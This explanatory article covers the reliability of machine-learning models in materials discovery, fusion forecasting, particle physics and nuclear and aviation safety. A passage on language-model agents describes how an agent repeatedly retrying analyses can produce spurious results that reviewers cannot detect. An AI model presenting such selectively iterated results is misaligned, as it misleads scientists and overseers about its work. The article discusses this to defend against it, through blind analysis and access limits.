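Suppose a team is looking for the strongest of 1,000 alloys, and all of them in fact have a strength of 500 megapascals. The model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. The alloy with the highest predicted strength is then simply the one with the largest upward error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x standard deviations, the probability that all 1,000 are below x is

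Φ(x)¹⁰⁰⁰

This reaches one-half at x = 3.2. The largest error averages slightly more, at 3.24 standard deviations, or 16 megapascals. The team will therefore expect a strength of about 516 megapascals and get 500.

A test on randomly chosen alloys would not reveal this, because the average size of the error on those alloys is only 4 megapascals. The same effect inflates the benchmark score of a network that a team picked as the best of 100.

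If the alloys really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Let σ be the standard deviation of the model's errors and τ that of the true strengths, which also follow a bell curve. The top score exceeds the average alloy's strength by about 3.24√(σ² + τ²), and error makes up a share σ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead. With σ = 5, the figures in megapascals are:

| Spread of true strengths, τ | Lead of the top score | Real part | Error |
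|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 5 | 23 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 10 | 36 | 29 | 7 |

Using the model is clearly worthwhile in the last row, but the error at the chosen alloy is still nearly twice the average test error.

The problem is worse when some candidates are unlike the training data. Suppose all 1,000 alloys are equally strong again, but ten contain an unfamiliar element and have errors with a standard deviation of 20. These ten raise the root-mean-square error of the whole list only from 5 to 5.4, but one of them gets the top score about nine times in ten, and the average error of the winner rises to about 31. Some searches follow the slope of the prediction instead of scoring a fixed list. Jakeman and colleagues point out that such a search may not converge unless the errors in the slope are also controlled.

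### Reducing the selection error

The simplest remedy is to make the chosen alloy, measure it and report the measurement instead of the prediction. But measurements have errors too. If the team makes 20 equally strong alloys and measures each once, with a standard error of 2 megapascals, the best will look almost 4 megapascals stronger than it is, on average. Measuring that alloy again and reporting only the new value removes this bias. Averaging the two values would keep half of it.

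It also helps to rank the alloys more cautiously, for example by subtracting twice the model's uncertainty from each prediction. In the example with the unfamiliar element, the best ordinary alloy would then score about 516 − 10 = 506, and the best unfamiliar one about 531 − 40 = 491. If the team mainly wants to improve the model, it can add the uncertainty instead, which favours unfamiliar alloys. A disappointing result then uses up one experiment but still provides data for improving the model. Both rules need realistic error bars, and the weather networks trained without strong storms showed that forecasts can agree and still be wrong.

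The team can also reserve some experiments for checking the model, such as 10 in every 100, chosen at random from the whole list. These give an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy across the list and can include candidates that the rule would never pick. If the model has wrongly rejected a fifth of the alloys on the list, ten random experiments have an 89% chance of including at least one of them. The random experiments can also serve as calibration cases for conformal prediction, although its guarantee won't cover an alloy chosen for its high score.

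### Forecasting fusion ignition

At the National Ignition Facility in California, part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), 192 lasers heat a cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. X-rays from the cylinder crush a tiny capsule of heavy hydrogen until its atoms fuse. Ignition means that the fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. In August 2021, a shot released 1.35 megajoules, about 70% of the laser energy. Repeat shots showed that the design was extremely sensitive to small flaws.

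*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the laboratory turned this variation into a forecast. The team ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with different values of eight inputs, representing things such as uneven X-rays and unwanted mixing of materials. They trained a neural surrogate on the results and used it to search, for each real shot, for the inputs that would reproduce the measurements. This took about a million evaluations, far too many for the simulator. Combining the shots gave them a probability distribution for the flaws.

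The next design had a thicker capsule and a laser energy of 2.05 megajoules, up from 1.9. Adapting the surrogate to a new design takes only dozens of new simulations, which is useful because time before a shot is short. The team then passed the old distribution of flaws through the adapted surrogate to get a distribution of energies, so the forecast assumed that the flaws would be much the same as before. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, a designer can question that assumption for each flaw separately, which would be harder with a network that predicted only the energy.

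By LLNL's own account, the resulting probability of ignition was 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. The team showed its forecast to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot on 5 December 2022, which released 3.15 megajoules.

The published probabilities differ. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% for the new design and 7% for the old one, and a seminar notice from Imperial College London gives around 50%. But Spears, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, put the pre-shot probability at more than 70%. Later changes to the model's physics may explain the difference. They raised the figure from 50% to 70%, according to *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*, Gizmodo's interview with team member Kelli Humbird. If so, only the lower figure was strictly a forecast.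 People who already know the result can unintentionally favour changes that fit it.

One success is fairly weak evidence about the accuracy of a 50% forecast, because the forecast made failure equally likely. The success does count against the view that the new design was no better than the old one, since ignition was three to seven times as probable under the team's forecast as under that view, depending on which published figures are right. But it doesn't show whether the model forecasts better than a designer who also guessed 50%. Distinguishing a true success rate of 50% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 40 shots, or about four years at the ten full-scale shots a year that Kustowski and colleagues mention. Comparing the predicted distribution of energies with the measured energies would take fewer shots, because each shot would provide more information than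 whether ignition occurred.

Humbird said much the same in LLNL's account: "one good prediction doesn't validate a model." Kustowski and colleagues state in their slides that later shots with the same laser energy validated the predictions. In the abstract of their talk, they more cautiously describe those shots as the beginnings of a validation set.

The model had limited influence on the 2022 shot. Human designers had chosen the thicker capsule with the help of conventional simulations, and the forecast mainly added to their confidence. The model would have more influence if the laboratory used it to choose between designs. Kustowski and colleagues calculated ignition probabilities of 83%, 93% and 74% for three untested designs. If the laboratory picked the second because it had the highest score, it should expect the true probability to be somewhat lower.

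### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory automates the whole cycle of choosing, running and analysing experiments, with robots doing the lab work. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable, or very nearly so. For each compound, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction. Crystals scatter X-rays at particular angles, and the resulting pattern of peaks helps identify the compound.

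A neural network identified the crystals in the sample, and a second program used Rietveld refinement to fit a calculated pattern to the measured one. If the target made up half the sample or less, another algorithm used the results so far to propose a new recipe. The laboratory tried 353 recipes in 17 days.

The paper first appeared as *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* and reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. About three months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the materials was new. They focused on 36 samples that the laboratory had classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help, and found at least one error in 35.

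| Error reported by Leeman and colleagues | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| Correct identification of a compound that was already in the database | 3 |

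The most common error is mistaking a disordered crystal for an ordered one. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two elements occupy the same positions at random. The A-Lab's target Mg₃NiO₄ was an ordered arrangement of magnesium and nickel, which should have produced an extra diffraction peak at about 21°, but that peak was missing. The spacing of the atoms instead matched a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Pure magnesium oxide has a repeat distance of 4.214 ångströms and pure nickel oxide 4.172. The sample had 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide, as expected from the recipe. The powder therefore had the intended composition but was not a new compound.

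X-ray diffraction cannot always distinguish an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Five of the targets contained lead and antimony, along with another metal such as tin or indium. Tin, indium and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals produce similar patterns. Chemists had already reported the disordered versions in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a new material to show that known ones can't explain the data equally well. Their own fits are limited because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't present the fits as definitive.

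The A-Lab team conceded part of the argument. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they intended "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that the training data had included by mistake and reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this analysis after publication. The corrected paper reports success on 36 of 57 targets and replaces "novel" with "inorganic" in its title. According to Dairaghi (2026), in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*, the correction came out in January 2026, more than two years after the original paper on the 17 days of robot work.

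The 36 confirmed compounds contradict the critics less directly than they seem to, because the two groups used different criteria. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if either the ordered or a partly disordered version forms, since their database can represent only ordered crystals. Leeman and colleagues asked whether a new compound had formed. The laboratory may well have made most of its targets without discovering a new compound.

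Synthesis worked best, although only 30% of the recipes produced their target and many samples contained by-products. Prediction was partly at fault, because a database that leaves out disorder can list a known material as new. Identification was the check that clearly failed. The programs looked for a fit that included the target, and nobody ruled out before publication that known materials fit equally well. The search for earlier reports of the compounds also fell short, and the corrected paper acknowledges that many targets were related to published compounds with the same or a similar composition.

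The network's confidence offered little protection against wrong matches. The team ran the network 100 times with Monte Carlo dropout and used the share of runs that agreed as the confidence. Every run depended on the same set of reference crystals, so all of them could agree on the closest match even if the right answer was missing from the set. A crystallographer could discover the problem from the missing peaks on a graph, without looking inside the network. Measuring the elements in each part of a sample could have resolved some of the doubtful cases.

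Human checking would also have been practical. Even at half a day for each of the 41 claimed successes, one expert could have finished in about a month. The case for automation is stronger if laboratories produce many more samples. In *Dara*, Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical for people to analyse every pattern as output grows. Their program, from the same research group, tries combinations of up to five known crystals and lists every combination that fits well. For a supposed new mixture, it also tests the more ordinary explanation that the sample contains the separate ingredients. When several answers fit, choosing between them requires an expert or another measurement.

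This divides the work better, because the program does the tedious search and people see the doubtful cases. But the program can't propose a crystal that isn't on its list of known ones, and Leeman and colleagues note that the main database lacks many known compounds, especially disordered ones.

Dairaghi reports on a slower project that shows what a well-checked claim can look like. A team led by Joseph Montoya at the Toyota Research Institute used machine learning to screen three-element oxides, chose six for the laboratory, and reported one new crystal. Success rates mean little until people agree on what counts as a success, so one in six is not necessarily a worse result than 41 in 58.

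### Data that nobody can recover

A chemist who doubts an A-Lab result can usually make the powder again, but collisions that the experiments at the Large Hadron Collider don't record are lost permanently. Protons collide there 40 million times a second, far too often for the experiments to record everything, so a system called a trigger decides within microseconds which collisions to keep, using only partly processed information. Physicists are developing neural networks for this job, and Grosso and colleagues also describe adaptive triggers that could shift recording capacity towards unusual collisions during a run.

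Discarding useful data is tolerable if physicists know how much they have lost. If a trigger keeps 60% of the collisions that contain a certain particle, they can divide the observed number by 0.6. The result is still valid, though they need more data than with a trigger that keeps 80%. But if they estimate 80% from a simulation and the real figure is 60%, they will underestimate the particle's rate by a quarter. Grosso and colleagues make the same distinction between inefficient and biased methods.

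Physicists therefore keep control samples that don't depend on the trigger they are testing. One kind is a random selection of all collisions, which shows how the network treats ordinary collisions but is of little use for rare ones. If the sample takes 100 collisions a second, something that happens once in a billion collisions would turn up about once every four months. To study collisions that the trigger would normally reject, physicists can also apply a looser requirement and keep, say, one in every 1,000 that pass it, counting each as 1,000 in the analysis.

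Physicists can also measure the network's efficiency using collisions collected by a different trigger. Suppose one trigger responds only to muons, which are heavy relatives of electrons, and the network responds to sprays of other particles. Physicists can take 1,000 muon-triggered collisions that contain a suitable spray and count how many the network would have kept. If it would have kept 900, its efficiency is 90%, give or take about one percentage point. This works only if the muon doesn't make the network more likely to accept the collision. Before giving a new network control, a team can run it beside the old trigger and record its decisions without acting on them.

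Physicists can't use any of these samples to measure how often the network would discard a kind of particle nobody has imagined. Dividing the recording capacity among several triggers that work differently is therefore safer than giving it all to the network with the best score. If the trigger adapts during a run, physicists also have to record which version was active at each moment, or they can't work out the efficiency afterwards.

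### Agents that carry out the analysis

Grosso and colleagues describe recent language-model agents that take a question in particle physics, choose the data, write and run the analysis code, and produce plots without a person approving each step. An agent can examine its output, change the code and try again until the result looks sensible. In 2026, Grosso and colleagues still regarded fully autonomous analysis with reliable iteration as an open problem.

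Repeated attempts reintroduce the selection error. If an agent tries 100 independent analyses of data that contain no new particle, the largest excess will average about 2.5 standard deviations, and the chance that at least one exceeds 3 is about 13%. The real effect is smaller because variations on one analysis share most of their data. But a person who sees only the final plot can't tell how many versions the agent tried.

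Grosso and colleagues want agents to use only simulated data while they improve an analysis, and the real data just once, for the final test. Physicists already do this and call it blind analysis. Looking at the data is another irreversible step, because someone who has seen a promising bump can't design the analysis as if they hadn't. Access restrictions on an agent can enforce this rule more strictly than a person's good intentions can, provided the real data are stored where the agent can't reach them.

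People do most of the review that such agents need. Physicists read the code, compare intermediate results with what they expect from physics, and check that the statistical method answers the intended question. Grosso and colleagues warn that this review can become as difficult as writing the analysis. Mathematicians can check an AI-written proof with a program, but no such program exists for a physics analysis, which may run without errors and still rest on a wrong assumption. A team can at least add an artificial signal of known size to simulated data and check whether the agent's analysis recovers it.

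Some planned systems will choose experiments too quickly for anyone to review each decision. LLNL's researchers hope that models will eventually compare a fusion shot with simulations and adjust the next one within milliseconds. People would have to set limits beforehand, such as which laser settings the model may choose and how far results may differ from its forecasts before the run is stopped.

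## Models in safety-critical design and operation

Regulators want evidence before anyone relies on a model for a reactor or an aircraft, because a mistake can kill people. The stakes are lower in a fusion experiment, where a misjudged shot wastes a target and some laser time. How much evidence regulators need depends on how engineers use the model's output.

Suppose a large coolant pipe breaks in a nuclear reactor. Water escapes, the fuel heats up, and the main worry is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. Engineers calculate this temperature with a slow simulator. They could use a neural surrogate of that simulator in three ways:

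- **To explore designs.** They use the surrogate to compare thousands of emergency cooling systems, then run the simulator on the best few.
- **As safety evidence.** They give the regulator the surrogate's temperatures as proof that the reactor is safe.
- **In operation.** They build the surrogate into the plant's control system, where its output helps to determine when a valve opens.

When engineers use a surrogate to explore designs, running its top-ranked designs in the simulator exposes any bad ones, and wrongly rejecting a good design costs only money. When the surrogate's output is the safety evidence, nobody recalculates most of the predictions, so the engineers have to show how large the errors can be under every condition the safety claim covers. For a model in operation, they must also show that it responds in time, copes with faulty sensors and can hand over safely to a person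 or another system. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that many proposed nuclear uses are in design or maintenance, where outputs may be easier to verify before use.

### Surrogates in French reactor studies

The French utility EDF and the French atomic energy commission, CEA, have worked for years on surrogates for accident simulators. *An efficient methodology for the analysis and modeling of computer experiments* (2017) describes a broken-pipe accident with 27 uncertain inputs, such as friction and condensation coefficients. The simulator is too slow for a full statistical analysis, so the method first selects the inputs statistically linked to the peak temperature and then fits a surrogate. In a similar study, *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*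 (2018), measuring each input's share of the uncertainty directly would have taken tens of thousands of simulator runs.

Engineers can also use a surrogate to search for the conditions that make an accident worst, as in *The ICSCREAM methodology* (2020). They can rerun the simulator on whatever the search finds, but those reruns reveal only false alarms. If the surrogate underestimates the temperature in the true worst case, the search misses that case and nobody reruns it. Missing a dangerous accident undermines the safety argument, so this kind of search needs much stronger evidence about the surrogate's errors than a search for good designs.

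A surrogate model's accuracy is hard to estimate from a small test set. *Numerical studies of the metamodel fitting and validation processes* (2010) tested a 53-input surrogate of a reactor accident. When test cases were chosen at random, the accuracy estimate varied enormously between test sets. Choosing cases by their distance from the training data gave much steadier estimates, which became precise at about 40 cases. These estimates measure average accuracy, so a surrogate that scores well can still make a rare, dangerous error.

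Much of this work uses Gaussian processes, but EDF now has a framework that also covers neural networks. *Towards the reliable use of metamodels in critical systems* (Bousquet and Iooss, 2026), a conference talk, proposes judging a surrogate model on conformity, robustness, explainability and transparency, with suitable methods and criteria for each. It applies the framework to passive cooling systems, which work without pumps. The abstract makes explainability a separate requirement but gives no threshold for it.

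### From an allowed failure rate to a number of tests

A worked example shows how demanding safety evidence can be. Suppose the regulator allows the cladding to exceed 1,200 °C in at most 2 of every 1,000 pipe breaks, and assume for simplicity that the simulator is exact. The engineer assigns half of the allowance to natural variation between accidents and half to errors in the surrogate.

The engineer first runs the surrogate on a million random combinations of the uncertain inputs. The predicted peaks follow a bell curve with a mean of 1,000 °C and a standard deviation of 50 °C. About 1 case in 1,000 lies more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, so natural variation uses up 155 °C of the 200 °C margin.

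The remaining 45 °C is the tolerable surrogate error. The true peak can exceed 1,200 °C only if the surrogate predicts more than 1,155 °C or its prediction is more than 45 °C too low. If each happens in at most 1 in 1,000 accidents, the true peak exceeds 1,200 °C in at most 2 in 1,000, even if the two are related.

The engineer then has to show that errors above 45 °C are that rare. This means comparing the surrogate with new simulator runs on n independent accidents, drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers. As with benchmark cases, ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p tests without a failure, or more exactly:

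n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/1,000, the engineer needs 2,995 tests without a failure. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740.

The engineer could instead run the simulator alone on 1,497 random accidents. If none exceeded 1,200 °C, that would show directly that fewer than 2 in 1,000 accidents do, with half as many runs as testing the surrogate takes. Testing a surrogate this thoroughly is worthwhile only if engineers will use it for many other calculations, such as the French sensitivity studies. Many reactor studies need only show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases stay within the limit, which takes 59 simulator runs.

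The engineer could run fewer tests by using the sizes of the errors as well as counting passes. If 100 tests gave errors with a standard deviation of 10 °C and the errors followed a bell curve, a prediction would be 45 °C too low only about 3 times in a million. But 100 tests can't establish that the curve holds so far from the mean, because a model can be accurate on all but one stop, like the hypothetical brake-disc surrogate.

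At one test an hour, the time needed soon becomes absurd.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Time at one test an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 2.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 340 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A team with 1,000 processors could run three million one-hour simulations in about four months, but nobody could run three million wind-tunnel tests. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours. Even 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to demonstrate that rate.

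Engineers can assess a conventional system without very long tests by inspecting its design for faults and calculating its failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. According to Adelard, both methods largely fail for a trained model, because nobody can trace a wrong output back to a faulty part. Engineers also cannot assume that the model will be right on an input that lies between two it handled correctly.

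### A trial review at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has rehearsed the review of an AI application with two national laboratories. Argonne wrote a mock application and Sandia developed a way to evaluate it (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*). The application was for software that monitors the sodium purification system at METL, an Argonne test facility for reactors cooled by liquid sodium. The system removes impurities by cooling some of the sodium in a part called the cold trap, where they crystallise and stay behind.

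The software uses a physics-based model, calibrated on training data, to predict what the sensors should read. A gap between prediction and measurement is a symptom of a fault. The software combines these symptoms with prior probabilities, which express how common each fault is, to rank the possible faults in components and sensors.

The reviewers first used a checklist to decide whether the application was ready for review. The checklist has four levels for each of five topics: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For transparency, a black box is at level 1. A model reaches level 3 if people have a useful mental picture of how it works, and level 4 if that picture is accurate.

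In the full evaluation, the reviewers asked about the method, the system's behaviour and its use in the plant. Their questions included:

- How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing?
- How did they verify the physics-based parts?
- How does accuracy vary with each input, and what happens if operators remove a faulty sensor?
- How can anyone check that the uncertainty estimates are calibrated?
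- How should the plant set the alarm threshold and the prior probabilities?
- When does the software need recalibrating, and how does it fit with normal maintenance procedures?

The choice of prior probabilities can reverse a diagnosis. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of cold-trap blockages and 30% of sensor faults. If blockages have a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and sensor faults 1 in 50, the chance that the symptom comes from a blockage rather than a sensor fault is 13%. If both priors are 1 in 1,000, the chance is 75%. A test set with equal numbers of each fault would not reveal that a model had wrongly assumed equal priors.

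Vilim and colleagues conclude that developers should think about deployment from the start, and that the most accurate model may not give the safest system. For future work, they want an AI's required accuracy to depend on how it affects the safety of the whole system. In the cold-trap example, suppose a fault occurs once in ten years and the plant can tolerate one undetected fault in 5,000 years. If the software is the only check, it may miss at most 1 fault in 500. If staff also analyse sodium samples and independently miss 1 fault in 50, the software may miss 1 in 10. Showing this with 95% confidence takes detecting 29 faults in a row, compared with 1,497 without the samples. Whether the software is accurate enough can therefore depend on the plant's other checks.

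The exercise is a fairly easy test of AI regulation because reviewers can verify the physical model at the centre of the system in the usual way. Dennis (2025), in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, expected the findings to appear as a Research Information Letter with options for evaluating other uses. The agenda on NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* page lists a presentation of the draft report on 12 March 2026, but the final report, originally due early that year, does not appear to be public yet.

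### What nuclear regulators want explained

Existing NRC guidance was not written for learned models. Dennis reports that a contractor found possible gaps in 71 regulatory guides. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the guides were generally insufficient for judging computations that use AI. This is a problem for anyone who submits a surrogate model's output as safety evidence. The contractor expects full testing of any safety system that contains AI, including tests of software malfunctions and of whether the system fails safely. The NRC's working group prefers writing guidance topic by topic to relying on outside AI standards, partly because existing standards do not readily fill the gaps.

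OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes a joint exercise in which regulators, operators and developers from countries including the US, Britain and France examined a hypothetical AI system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. The participants considered explainability essential to a safety case but not enough when the safety implications are high. They also wanted several independent layers of protection, representative data, and reasons for each output that an auditor could check and express in numbers.

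Adelard likewise recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before concentrating on the AI component. Operators would need a way to question the model's reasoning and the data behind it, which may be hard to provide when the data set is very large. A supervisor helps only if they can recognise a problem and act in time, and the study warns against putting a person in charge mainly so that there is someone to blame.

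British rules for computer-based safety systems require evidence of excellent production and a separate, independent assessment. Adelard finds both difficult for AI. Good development practice is still changing, and following it may not prevent errors in a trained model. Independent assessors often have little choice but to test the model from outside, so they again have to decide how many tests are enough. Explanations could help them choose better tests, but can't be used to determine a failure rate.

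### Aircraft structures and onboard software

Certification by analysis means using calculations instead of some physical tests to show that an aircraft meets a safety rule. Manufacturers still certify airframes largely through physical testing, which has contributed to an excellent safety record but is slow and expensive. ASME's VVUQ 90 standard covers the evidence they need to rely more on simulation. In *VVUQ 90 Credibility Assurance Framework for Aircraft Structures*, Syberg of Boeing, who chairs the subcommittee behind the standard, outlines a four-step process with a credibility assessment after each step. The amount of checking depends on how critical the use is and how mature the simulation method is.

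A manufacturer can also reuse evidence from an earlier, similar structure. This makes sense for a program that solves the equations of mechanics, because those equations still hold if the manufacturer lengthens the fuselage. That reasoning doesn't apply to a neural surrogate trained only on the original length, so a reviewer should ask for new evidence even when the two aircraft look similar. Syberg's abstract does not mention machine learning or explainability.

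Developers of conventional flight software trace each requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, but nobody can do this with the weights of a neural network running on board an aircraft. The standards organisations SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to deal with this problem. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the committee's guidelines on developing and assuring machine-learned systems, a date the committee appears to have missed. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), the notice that released the draft for comment, describes a process standard and doesn't mention explainability. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists separate reports on human factors, due at the end of 2026, and on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027.

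The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules as well as guidance, and in November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains that the requirements would depend on how much authority an AI system has and how much it affects safety. They cover explainability, technical robustness, risk mitigation and human oversight. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, the agency wants systems to be "operationally understandable". This suggests that an explanation has to be useful to the people operating the system as well as to its developers. For example, a pilot with seconds to act needs a much shorter explanation than an accident investigator does.

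EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. According to EASA, the proposed third issue of its separate guidance, the AI Concept Paper, extends to systems operating with no person present. A paper that EASA (2026) presented in September still listed this issue as proposed. Companies can see what European regulators are likely to want, but they don't yet have a finished set of rules to follow to certify a neural network.

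### Protection when the model is wrong

Since testing can't rule out very rare errors, engineers need other ways to stop an error from causing harm. One is independent recalculation. In the pipe-break example, about 230 of every 10,000 predictions are above 1,100 °C. If the engineer reruns the simulator on all of those, an unsafe case will be missed only if the surrogate's prediction is at least 100 °C too low, instead of 45 °C. This takes far less computing than simulating every case. A second network trained on the same simulations would be a poor substitute for the simulator, because it could easily make the same mistake as the surrogate.

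A model in operation also needs a monitor that detects inputs outside the validation domain. Participants in the international exercise wanted tight boundaries to keep an AI within its training conditions, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). The Dubai storm showed that inputs can form an unfamiliar combination even when each value is familiar, so the monitor should measure how far the combined inputs are from the tested cases. Its threshold also matters because operators might start to ignore alarms if too many are false. With one check a second and one false alarm in every 10,000 checks, they would get about nine false alarms a day.

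Adding a monitor can greatly reduce undetected errors, but showing that it does takes extensive testing unless engineers can analyse the monitor itself, for instance because it follows a simple physical rule. If the model goes wrong once in 1,000 uses and the monitor misses one error in 1,000, an undetected error occurs once in a million uses. Showing that the monitor misses so few would take about 3,000 test errors, and the model would need about three million uses to produce them. Engineers can create errors deliberately, but only of kinds they have thought of.

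A conventional fallback can be stronger than a safeguard that has to recognise the model's mistakes. For example, a reactor can have a separate system that shuts it down whenever a measured temperature passes a limit, whatever the AI is doing. The fallback has to act before the danger develops and must not rely on the same faulty sensor as the model. It also has to lead to a safe state. A reactor can be shut down if cooling continues afterwards, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another way of controlling it.

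These safeguards apply to a particular version of a model. Retraining to fix one error can change the output for every other input, so Adelard expects developers to repeat all the tests after each change. In the pipe-break example, that means another 2,995 comparisons, and the engineer needs new cases if the old ones influenced the retraining. Adelard thinks that assuring a model that keeps learning in operation is probably infeasible in most cases, because every change it might make would have to be safe. Wu and colleagues stress reproducibility for reactor licensing. A plant should keep the data, settings and weights of each approved version so that it can investigate errors and go back if a new version is worse. It should also treat a new sensor or altered operating procedure as a possible reason for retesting, even if the model hasn't changed.

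### When reviewers stop checking

Several of these safeguards rely on people, who may check less carefully once they trust a system. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews the evidence on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. In flight simulators, more automation improved performance and reduced pilots' mental workload, but the pilots watched their main instruments less. Some pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert shut one down when they received such an alert in the simulator.

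The most precise figures come from medicine. In an experiment with clinicians in 13 US states, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points over the level without AI, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with an explanation, the loss was 9.1 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement. This is a reason not to treat explainability as a safeguard in itself, although a different kind of explanation might work better.

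These experiments show that people follow bad advice, but they don't directly show that nuclear reviewers will check less over the years. Reviewers have months to make a decision, work within several layers of review and must write down their reasons. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear regulation is limited, but argues that slow work has its own risks, such as growing used to a reliable tool and losing the skills to work without it. Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

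A more accurate AI tool can let more errors through if reviewers come to trust it and catch a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose a tool makes 5 mistakes in every 100 findings and an alert reviewer catches 80% of them, so 1 gets through. A better version makes only 2 mistakes per 100 findings, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 25% of them, so 1.5 get through on average.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes a project that uses the METL case to test AI agents as intermediaries between the regulator and applicants. In more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, 95% of the exchanges contained no issue that would block approval, and the agents are meant to resolve these routine matters. Dave estimates that licensing could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for an earlier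 reactor. However, a reviewer who regularly sees the agents handle routine exchanges correctly may be less likely to notice when they misclassify a serious one.

Reviewers can reduce the risk by recording their own judgement before seeing the AI's, tracing its findings to the original documents and regularly reviewing some cases without it. Stein reports that people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, but that just following procedures did not give the same protection. Training works better when it includes deliberate automation failures instead of only warnings about them. A regulator could apply the same idea to daily work by planting known errors in a few AI-generated reviews and counting how many the staff catch.
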